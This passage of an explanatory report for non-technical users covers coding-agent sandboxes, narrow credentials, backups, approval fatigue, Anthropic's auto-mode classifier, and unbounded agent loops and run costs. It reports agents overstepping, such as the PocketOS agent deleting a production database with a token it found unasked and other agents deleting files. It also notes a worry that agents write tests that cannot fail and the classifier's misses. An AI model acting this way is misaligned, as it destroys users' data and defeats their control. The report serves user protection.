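| Railway | A 48-hour delay before deleted storage disappears; review of destructive steps by its own agent | Carry out those steps after approval | How much each access token can do; whether to turn on backups |

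Claude Code leaves the most to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, its sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and a Linux layer inside Windows, but commands on ordinary Windows run without it. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. Users can run a short test to confirm that the sandbox is working, but a non-technical user has to know that the test exists. Even with the sandbox on, the default settings mainly limit where commands can write. The user has to change another setting to stop commands from reading the rest of the home folder.

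In Codex, by contrast, the sandbox is on by default and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox makes the project's version history read-only, so the agent's commands cannot destroy the record of earlier versions. Codex asks the user when a command needs the internet or a folder outside the workspace. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the internet and any secrets the user has supplied. The system removes those secrets before the agent begins work, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

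These defaults are safer, but a user can easily undo them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* shows a selector next to the message box with "Full access" as one of three options. A manager whose agent keeps stopping to ask for internet access may well choose "Full access" so that the work can continue.

Replit's most important limit is that the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. This would have stopped the deletion that Lemkin suffered. The agent can still read patients' names and complaints, however, and structural changes can still do damage. If the agent removes a column of phone numbers during development, publishing the new version removes that column from the live database too, although Replit flags such changes and asks for approval first. If the manager connects a database from another company, she presumably loses this protection, since it covers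 only the production database that Replit manages.

### Separate data and narrow credentials

A sandbox restricts the agent while it builds the site, but it does not make the published site safe, because that site runs on other computers and has its own access to the database. If the site's code lets any visitor fetch the appointments, the sandbox will not prevent it.

Isolating an agent on the user's computer also can't stop it from misusing a remote service through valid credentials. To publish a website, an agent needs a credential for the hosting company and a sandbox that lets it connect there. The company's computers then carry out any command the credential permits.

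On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found a credential that did not match. Without being asked, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of online storage) at Railway. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

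Jer Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and had no idea that it could delete storage. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company did offer tokens for a single project, but its setup screens made it easy to create one that covered the whole account. Even a project token might not have saved PocketOS, because web addresses normally belong to the live site's project and none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of operation. A token that could change addresses but not delete storage would have prevented the loss, as would keeping the token where the agent could not read it.

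Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same pattern among the company's own staff. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents went further than anyone intended, including one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. The company separates overeager behaviour, in which an agent takes liberties to finish the task, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. It used a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

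Newer models still make such mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. Keeping separate test and production databases is not enough if the agent has the password to both. Giving the agent only a test credential that could not access production would have prevented this loss.

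Some products never give the agent powerful credentials. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent has a restricted credential for submitting changes to a project. A proxy outside the sandbox checks which project and which branch (a separate line of work within the project) the change is for, and only then attaches the real credential. This works well for services Anthropic has planned for. For any other service, such as a text-messaging or payment company, the manager has to find out herself what each key can do, and many services describe those rights in terms only a programmer would understand. Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on agents' authority among the problems researchers still have to solve.

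### Backups and tested recovery

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to have been deleted too. The most recent other copy was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers waited for cars. Railway later recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but PocketOS had to rely on the hosting company for this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

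Before the incident, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions that a program requested directly had no such delay. Railway (2026) extended the delay to those requests and blamed agents' lack of hesitation, since they make the next call where a person would pause before a bad command. Such a delay suits non-technical users because they don't have to do anything beforehand, but it helps only if they notice the loss in time.

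It also does not cover every way of losing data. In July 2026 a hobbyist wrote on Railway's support forum that the company's own agent had wiped a production database (denseflux, 2026, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). No backup was switched on. The company's automated reply apologised but said that Railway does not restore data after actions by the user, including actions its agent takes on the user's behalf. The customer and Railway disagreed about whether the customer's plan offered backups. Less than three months earlier, Abdelwahab had written that the agent held all destructive steps for the user to review. A recent backup outside the agent's reach would have limited the damage.

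Files on a personal computer need the same protection. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was assigned to rebuild a test environment in September 2026. The test folder contained junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond repair, and the owner had no copy on another machine. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code, whose sandbox does not run on ordinary Windows. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the test folder should have prevented the deletion, if the live files were outside it. A remote copy that the agent had no permission to delete would have let the owner restore the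 project.

These are individual accounts, some from those harmed, and they do not show how often agents destroy data. But they agree that a backup must be recent, complete, and impossible to erase with the agent's credentials.

The owner also needs to know that she can restore it. In 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, and the backup system turned out to have failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The agent was not doing a coding job, and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", but a clinic's untested backup can fail in the same way.

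Replit already provides much of this. It keeps a continuous history of each production database and by default lets the owner restore it to any second of the past seven days. The manager can also view the data from an earlier moment without changing anything, which lets her rehearse part of a recovery. Checking yesterday's version of the appointments shows her where the controls are and whether the history is there.

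A real restoration replaces the live data with the older data, so returning to Monday morning erases every booking patients have made since. After that, she can go further back but not forward again. The restoration also leaves the application's code unchanged, and code from Thursday may not work with a database from Monday. Replit can make separate, complete daily backups that do not depend on the seven-day window, but only on paid plans and only if the user switches them on.

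### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Most coding agents can also ask the user before they run a command. The clinic manager can't answer well because she doesn't know what the command does, which copy of the data it affects or whether she can reverse it. Even a programmer would have found it hard to judge the command that deleted the PocketOS database, because it identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not contain the word "production".

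People who can read commands rarely refuse them. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. But many users also choose not to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

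To see whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a direct sign of approval fatigue. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than an owner would be. On the other hand, the danger was obvious to anyone who could read the command, and the manager cannot read commands.

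One remedy is to sandbox the agent so that it asks for permission less often. An agent that can't reach beyond the project folder needs no permission for routine work inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but did not report whether its staff looked more carefully at the prompts that remained.

The other remedy is to have a second model decide in the user's place whether an action may run. In Anthropic's auto mode, this model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks them. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning could lead it to a bad decision. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans since August 2026, which moves ordinary users towards the higher levels of autonomy.

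The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

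All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, and they compare auto mode with people who click through prompts, not with careful experts. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up", for example, could mean tidying the code or deleting old records. Non-technical users tend to word their requests loosely, so they may run into this problem more often than Anthropic's engineers did. The company has strengthened the classifier since then, but it still recommends that people personally review important changes to production systems, which the manager can't do without help.

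Auto mode also goes back to asking the user for approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user who cannot read code then has to judge individual commands in exactly the sessions where the agent has repeatedly tried something that looked dangerous.

Users seem to do better with questions about the work as a whole. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run something. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap does not prove that they read plans more carefully. Replit also lets users judge the whole work before publishing. When a new version would alter the live database, the user can first try the application on a temporary copy with the changes already made. The manager can then check whether next week's appointments are still there.

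## Preventing runs that never end

A sandbox limits what an agent can access, but not how long it runs. If the agent building the booking site can't get the confirmation email to arrive, it may keep trying all night without leaving its permitted folder. The manager then finds out from her bill, or from a notice that she has used up her monthly allowance.

A run that never ends can have three different causes. The program around the model may repeat a step without limit, so that one answer it can't read makes it send the model the same request again and again. Or the program may have proper limits but the agent makes no progress within them, for instance because it keeps rewriting an email's text when the real fault is a missing password for the email service. Or the user may keep the run going by pasting every new error message back into the conversation.

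Autonomous agents have had this problem from the start. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, let OpenAI's GPT-4 set its own tasks to reach a goal the user typed in. Users soon complained that it got stuck repeating itself, and its documentation warned that it might run forever in the mode that didn't ask for their approval. Today's agents are far more capable, but they still work in a loop that continues until something stops it.

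### Program paths with no bound

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published programs for paths that can repeat without limit. They define an infinite agentic loop as a fault in a program's structure in which a path leads from the result of one step back to another call to a model, tool or agent, each pass costs money or adds to the stored text, and no effective limit covers the path. Every agent repeats steps, so repetition alone does not count as a fault. An exit that depends on the model does not count as a limit, because a loop that runs until the model stops calling tools will usually end but is not guaranteed to.

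One of their confirmed cases is a planner in an open-source project called LiteRAG. It asks a model for a plan and passes the answer to a parser, which is code that turns text into a structure the rest of the program can use. The loop works like this:

1. The program marks the task as unsuccessful and starts a loop that runs until the mark changes.
2. It asks the model for a plan, which costs money.
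3. If the parser can read the plan, the program marks the task as successful.
4. If the parser can't read it, the program discards the error, leaves the mark as it was and returns to step 2.
5. If a later check rejects a readable plan, the program resets the mark and again returns to step 2.

Most of the time the model presumably returns a usable plan and nobody notices the fault. But when it doesn't, the program has no retry cap, time limit or token budget to end the run. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, so each attempt is longer and costs more than the one before.

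Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find such paths by reading source code without running it. The tool translates a project into a common list of elements, such as loops, calls to models and tools, additions to stored text, exits and limits. The list includes hidden connections that an agent framework, a ready-made kit for building agents, creates, for example when one agent hands a job to another. IAL-Scan then joins the elements into a graph and looks for cycles, which are routes that lead back to their starting point. For each cycle, it checks whether the running agent can reach it, whether a pass costs money or adds text, what decides if another pass follows, and whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. GPT-5.5 then discards the candidates that look harmless, and two researchers read the rest.

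The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects built with eight frameworks. Its code analysis found 340 possible failures, GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversations among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
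| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the program without a bound | 7 | 10.3% |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 7.4% |

The affected projects make up only 0.7% of those searched. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found seven more failures when they checked alerts from two other methods, and because GPT-5.5's filtering varied, keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 in two repeat runs. However, the study counted paths that could run without end and did not record how often any of them had.

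The study also provides little evidence about the agent the manager is using, because it covers programs that other people built on agent frameworks. It leaves out runs that merely fail to make progress, since source code alone can't reveal them. Its findings apply more directly to what she might ask an agent to build. Suppose she wants a chat assistant on her site that answers patients' questions and books their appointments. If the coding agent builds it on one of these frameworks and omits a bound on its loop, the loop will run in production at her expense. An outsider could set it off by sending ordinary input, which is all that Hou and colleagues assume an attacker can do.

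She could ask another coding agent to look for the fault, but the results are mixed. In the researchers' comparison, Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, but it raised 140 alerts in total and timed out or failed on 75 of 264 projects. It had only three minutes for each project, so a longer search might do better.

### Work without progress

Customers of coding tools have described long runs that did nothing useful. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, one user reports that an agent fell into an endless search and used more than 100 million tokens before the user stopped it by hand. The user says Cursor's support staff refused any credit because charges beyond the plan's allowance are non-refundable, even when a bug causes them.

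In *Infinity request loop*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes how it kept reading and processing the same files until the credits ran out. This happened with both Google's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that the fault was in the harness, the software that runs the model. Customers can't easily tell a software fault from an agent that has lost track of its task, because in both cases the screen shows activity and the balance falls. Single, unconfirmed reports like this one can't show how common such runs are.

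A stuck agent often has no clear sign that it is stuck. For example, it changes an email template, sends a test, reads the error and changes something else. Each step is a sensible response to the previous one, and the lack of progress is visible only across the whole series. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people new to agents as they used two commercial products for tasks such as planning a holiday. One of the five barriers they identified was that the agents lacked the metacognitive abilities (roughly, the capacity to monitor one's own work) needed for good collaboration. The tasks did not involve programming, but a developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues made a similar complaint about coding agents, which "can get stuck in debug loops".

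An agent is also more likely to repeat itself if it loses the record of what it has tried. Willison (2026), drawing on Anthropic's own analysis, describes how this happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. To make old sessions faster to resume, Anthropic began clearing the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. A bug then cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model seem "forgetful and repetitive". This would have most affected users who leave a job and come back to it. Willison, an experienced programmer, estimated that he spent more time in resumed sessions than in new ones.

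### Thirty-one error messages in a row

Huang and colleagues mention a person who pasted 31 consecutive error messages into a coding agent, as a sign that non-professionals struggle to debug. The case comes from *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven recordings of people building software with AI and 13 videos of people giving opinions about it. The person, identified only as V5, had no professional training in programming and was building a web application with Claude Code.

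For about an hour, V5 sent nothing but error messages, hoping that the agent would fix the fault. Over the session of nearly five hours, 43 of V5's 79 prompts contained a copied error message. V5 never opened a file of code and spent more than half the time waiting for the agent. "I assume the AI knows what it's doing," V5 said, while complaining of getting the same errors. V5 had also switched off the agent's requests for permission to run commands.

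The researchers use "rolling the dice" to mean repeating a request without adding any information. This made up nearly 40% of V5's prompts, and about as much for a professional who was building a game in an unfamiliar field and did not read the code either. For the other five people, who read the code or knew the field, the share was typically under 20%. The habit seems to depend less on a person's job than on whether they can see what is wrong. Even an experienced developer told Huang and colleagues of trying perhaps 30 times to get an agent to produce an animated banner. These percentages come from only seven recordings, some of them performances for an audience, so they can't be used to estimate how many users get stuck this way.

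Pasting an error message back to the agent is a reasonable first move, because models produce different answers to the same request and the message often contains what the agent needs. But a series of failures is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. If each paste had an independent 30% chance of fixing the fault, five failures in a row would have a probability of 17%, but 31 in a row would happen about once in 63,000 series. Long before the 31st failure, it is more likely that the agent lacks something the error message does not contain. If the messages had been different each time, they might have meant progress through a chain of separate faults, but V5's complaint suggests otherwise.

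Limits on a single run do not stop this kind of loop, because each message the user pastes starts a new run and resets the turn count. Each run ends normally when the agent announces a fix. If the user does not stop, only a limit across many runs, such as a monthly allowance, will eventually end the loop.

Chou and colleagues suggest that tools could import error messages automatically so that people don't have to copy them. Current agents already do this for errors that appear where they are working. This is convenient, but it removes the moment when a person might have decided to stop.

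One programmer in the videos gave up on the agent, read the code and repaired it by hand, which the manager can't do. Others tried to get unstuck by starting a new conversation, switching to another model or going back to a saved version, all of which she could do. The study records these habits but does not test whether they work. Stopping early saves tokens and, more importantly, can protect the program, since repeated fixes can damage parts that used to work.

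### What a long run costs

A model keeps no memory of its own from one turn to the next, so the harness sends it the whole conversation every time. Long runs therefore cost much more than their length suggests. Suppose a run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each turn adds 3,000 tokens of commands, code and results. The first turn processes 20,000 input tokens, the second 23,000 and the third 26,000. Over *n* turns, the total is

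20,000 × *n* + 3,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

A 20-turn run processes 0.97 million input tokens. A 200-turn run processes 63.7 million, about 66 times as many, because the second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns.

Caching reduces the bill because the AI company keeps text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The table assumes that every repeated token comes from the cache and ignores any extra charge for storing it.

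| | 20 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 0.97 million | 63.7 million |
| Input cost without caching | $7.76 | $509.60 |
| Input cost with caching | $0.79 | $17.55 |

The company charges separately for what the model writes, at $40 per million tokens. If the model writes 1,000 of the 3,000 tokens that each turn adds, 200 turns cost another $8.

A token count is therefore a poor guide to the bill. At these prices, the 100 million tokens in the Cursor report would cost between $20 and $800 if they were all input, depending on how many came from the cache. Many users never see such a calculation because they pay for a monthly plan or buy credits, but a long run uses those up too.

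The cache also expires if a session is idle for too long, so an agent can lose it while waiting for a slow test to finish. By turn 200 in the example, the conversation is 617,000 tokens long, and reading it once costs about $4.94 at full price, compared with about $0.12 from the cache. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that background helper agents set a command aside after three minutes, partly to avoid losing the cache.

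Context compaction also saves money. The harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, so later turns have less to reread. If it did this after every 50 turns in the example and continued from 30,000 tokens each time, the 200 turns would process about 21 million input tokens, including the reading needed to write the summaries, which is a third of the original total. But if a summary leaves out a repair the agent has already tried, the agent may try it again.

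Compaction can also fail to free enough space in the context window. A reply in the *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* thread advises users to check the size of their AGENTS.md file, which compaction does not shorten. If such text nearly filled the window, each summary would free very little space and the harness would soon have to compact again.

Caching and compaction make each turn cheaper, but they don't end a run. They may even delay somebody noticing it, since a charge of $18 causes less alarm than one of $510.

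### What each limit stops and misses

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | A run that keeps calling the model and its tools | A single turn that never ends; turns taken by other agents; the next run the user starts |
| Time limit | A command that hangs, or a model that goes on thinking | Fast spending, especially by many agents at once |
| Spending limit | Any run whose counted cost reaches a set amount | Costs outside the count; waste below the limit |
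| Retry cap | The same failed request, sent repeatedly | Attempts that differ slightly; a larger loop around the retries |
| Repetition detection | Identical or nearly identical steps | Varied attempts that all fail |

Most of the evidence on how these limits perform comes from release notes, customers' reports and the code analysis by Hou and colleagues. It shows how limits fail, but not which setting would suit someone like the manager.

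In March 2026, a Cursor user reported in *Subagents get stuck thinking* that a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, had spent more than 30 minutes apparently thinking in circles. It used a million tokens, accomplished nothing and stopped only because it had overfilled its context window. All of this could happen within one turn, so even a two-turn cap might not have stopped it. A ten-minute time limit would have, and the user asked for a control of that kind. A reply in the thread called the fault a known issue.

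However, how long a run lasts is a poor guide to what it costs. Twenty subagents working in parallel can do 200 minutes of paid work in ten minutes, and an agent that spends an hour waiting for a slow installation may cost almost nothing.

Retries help when the cause of an error is temporary, such as a busy server, but not when the same request will always fail. In *Claude agents (Sonnet/Opus 4.6 thinking) frequently hit “maximum token output exceed” error*, an Antigravity user complains that when an answer exceeded the permitted length, the tool retried automatically and often hit the same error. A low retry cap would end these attempts quickly, but it would also end an overnight job after a short outage. Claude Code lets users choose between these risks. Users can normally set at most 15 retries, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.199*, but an optional setting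 removes that cap and raises the default number of retries to 300 for some temporary errors.

Repetition detection looks for the symptom itself, but a strict detector would also interrupt useful work. The work on failures in multi-agent systems found that agents repeat steps in successful runs too. A detector that compares exact commands can miss a real loop. For example, if the agent changes one word of the confirmation email before each test, no two steps are identical.

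A spending limit is the easiest of the five for the manager to understand, and it applies whatever the cause of the problem. She can decide that the booking site is worth $50 without knowing what a turn is. But the limit does not show whether the money she spent achieved anything. It also has to count everything that spends her money, and one widely used tool's limit recently failed to do that.

### Limits that do not cover the whole loop

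Claude Code has an option that ends a run once its cost reaches a set dollar amount. Until July 2026, this limit did not stop subagents working in the background. According to Ishikawa (2026) in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, the program now starts no new subagents and halts those already running when spending reaches the limit. Before this change, a user who set a limit of $10 could have paid more without any warning.

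The same release changed how many subagents can exist. In June, Anthropic had allowed subagents to start their own subagents, with a limit of five levels to prevent runaway trees (Anthropic, 2026). A tree with limited depth can still be very wide. If every agent started three others, five levels would contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 subagents. About six weeks later, the company turned nesting off by default and limited a session to 20 subagents at a time (Anthropic, 2026). Users can change both settings. The limit of 20 restricts how fast a session can spend, but new subagents can replace those that finish, so the total needs a separate limit.

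Subagents can also save money. Each has its own context window, so the main agent does not have to reread everything a subagent looked at. Anthropic also recommends giving suitable tasks to cheaper models. The danger is a limit that counts only the main agent's work.

Hou and colleagues found the same weakness in the programs they examined, and built their detector to look for it. A turn cap on an inner agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. Suppose the manager's coder agent may take at most 50 turns, and a tester agent sends the work back whenever the confirmation email fails to arrive. The coder changes the template, stops after 40 turns and reports success. The tester finds no email and returns the job, and the coder starts again with a new limit of 50 turns. The process never ends, even though each run stays within its limit. Capping the outer loop would end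 it, but limits on nested loops multiply, so modest limits can still allow a very long run. With a cap of ten rounds, as in Donato's experiment with an assessor, the coder could take up to 500 turns.

An exit can also be in the wrong place. In bisheng, an open-source project for building AI applications, an outer loop keeps calling the model as long as its replies contain requests to use tools. An inner loop handles those requests and contains a command to leave, but that command ends only the inner loop, so the outer one continues. Checking only whether the code has an exit would not catch this mistake.

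Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget for the whole path, including any agents it calls, and also limit the growth of stored text. This would particularly help non-technical users, who can't tell which loop a limit applies to and for now depend on the product's defaults.

Users may not be able to stop a run by closing the program. Since May 2026, Claude Code has offered background sessions that, according to Anthropic, keep running without a window attached. A separate screen lists which sessions are working, finished or waiting for an answer. The July release fixed a fault, most noticeable on Windows, that could make background commands impossible to stop.

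### The case for long unattended runs

Strict limits can also stop runs that are long for good reasons. The extra rounds of feedback in *Asuka-Bench* let Claude Sonnet 4.6 finish every project, and Replit's agents worked for two days on their monitoring system. A cap of 50 turns would have ended the Replit job in its first hours and left the customer paying for an unfinished program.

Some programmers repeat runs on purpose. In 2025, the developer Geoffrey Huntley popularised a technique he called Ralph, in which a short script gives an agent the same written instructions each time the agent stops. The agent starts every round with an empty conversation and reads the project's files to find out what remains to be done. This avoids much of the rereading in a long run. In the earlier example, ten rounds of 20 turns process 9.7 million input tokens, compared with 63.7 million for one run of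 200 turns. The saving shrinks if the agent needs many turns in each round to work out what it did in the last one.

Commercial tools can now run an agent repeatedly. Claude Code's "/loop" command can let the agent schedule its own next round when it finishes the current one. Until November 2026, if the agent did not schedule another round, the program started one anyway. Anthropic then changed the default so that the loop ends, although users can restore the old behaviour. The change matters most to people who keep the default settings.

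A deliberate loop needs a reliable test for when the work is finished. One programmer in the videos that Chou and colleagues studied recommended writing the tests by hand first, then letting the model produce code until every test passed. That way, the agent doesn't decide for itself when the work is done. But if the site has no password for the email service, no code can make the email test pass, so the loop also needs a spending limit. If the agent writes the tests, the loop may instead stop before the work is done. Another programmer in the study asked for tests that "properly" passed, for fear that the agent would write one that could never fail. The manager can say in ordinary language that a patient must receive an email, but she can't tell whether the test in the code checks for it.

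None of the developers Huang and colleagues surveyed said agents were suitable for completely autonomous work. Agents have improved since then, but the developers' objection was partly about judgement, and an agent makes more decisions alone during a longer run.

When a limit ends a run, the files stay as they were at that moment. The agent may have added a field for the patient's email address to the booking form but not yet to the database. If the agent was working on a test copy, the manager can raise the limit and let it continue, or go back to an earlier version. If it was working on the live system, patients may no longer be able to book.

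## How errors accumulate during a long build

A build can stay within its limits on time and money and still produce a broken program, because a long job gives the agent many chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, a job has *n* steps, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that every step succeeds is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has a 90% chance.

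An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would do so about 99% of the time, so a short trial is a poor guide to a long build. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* as roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its success rate on each step. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take on a job about ten times as long.

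### The half-life model

Nobody can count in advance the steps needed to build a booking site, so researchers often measure a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software tasks measured this way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes, based on METR's early results, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, *h*, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*.

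Suppose an agent's half-life is eight hours, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so the agent has a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task could take a person only about seven minutes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added an exponent, *k*, so that the chance of success became 0.5 to the power (*t*/*h*)ᵏ. With *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and with a smaller *k* the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6. For an agent with a 50% chance at eight hours, the two versions give these results:

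| Length of task for a skilled person | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% |

The newer version predicts higher success rates on long jobs and lower ones on short jobs than the older version does. Its predictions for very reliable work are uncertain, because another curve that fits the data about equally well puts the task length for 99% success 20 times higher.

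The falling rate doesn't show that an agent becomes safer to trust once a build is well under way, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The long tasks that an agent still completes are mostly of kinds that are easy for it, so average success declines slowly with length even if the risk of failure rises during each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of average success against task length can never rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks.

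Zhao also tested the effect of length directly, by giving two openly available models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was twice as long. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read.

### Repairs and knock-on errors

The steps of a real build affect one another. Agents repair some of their mistakes, so the simple model overstates the risk of failure. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing a 100-step job with none rises from 37% to 90%.

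An agent can repair only the mistakes it detects. Any other mistake, such as wrongly assuming that every appointment lasts half an hour, stays in the code and affects whatever the agent builds on it.

Sinha and colleagues looked for another way errors might accumulate. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first sum right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

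To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' conversation histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. The most likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so it is more likely to make a mistake when the history is full of them. Larger models handled long histories better but were still prone to copying their own errors. Telling a model to check its answers helped only partly, while removing the old history reduced the problem.

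Newer models have largely overcome this effect. When Sinha and colleagues tested thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5, a thinking model, could also add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while large models answering without reasoning managed no more than six. The leading coding agents now run on thinking models, so self-conditioning in the conversation is probably a minor danger for the clinic manager.

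However, adding numbers is much simpler than building software, and a coding agent's mistakes stay in the project's files after the conversation is gone.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and agents are usually several times faster.

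| Model | Time horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Probably 50% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports it along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally based on 50% success, so a one-week horizon means about an even chance of completing a week-long task.

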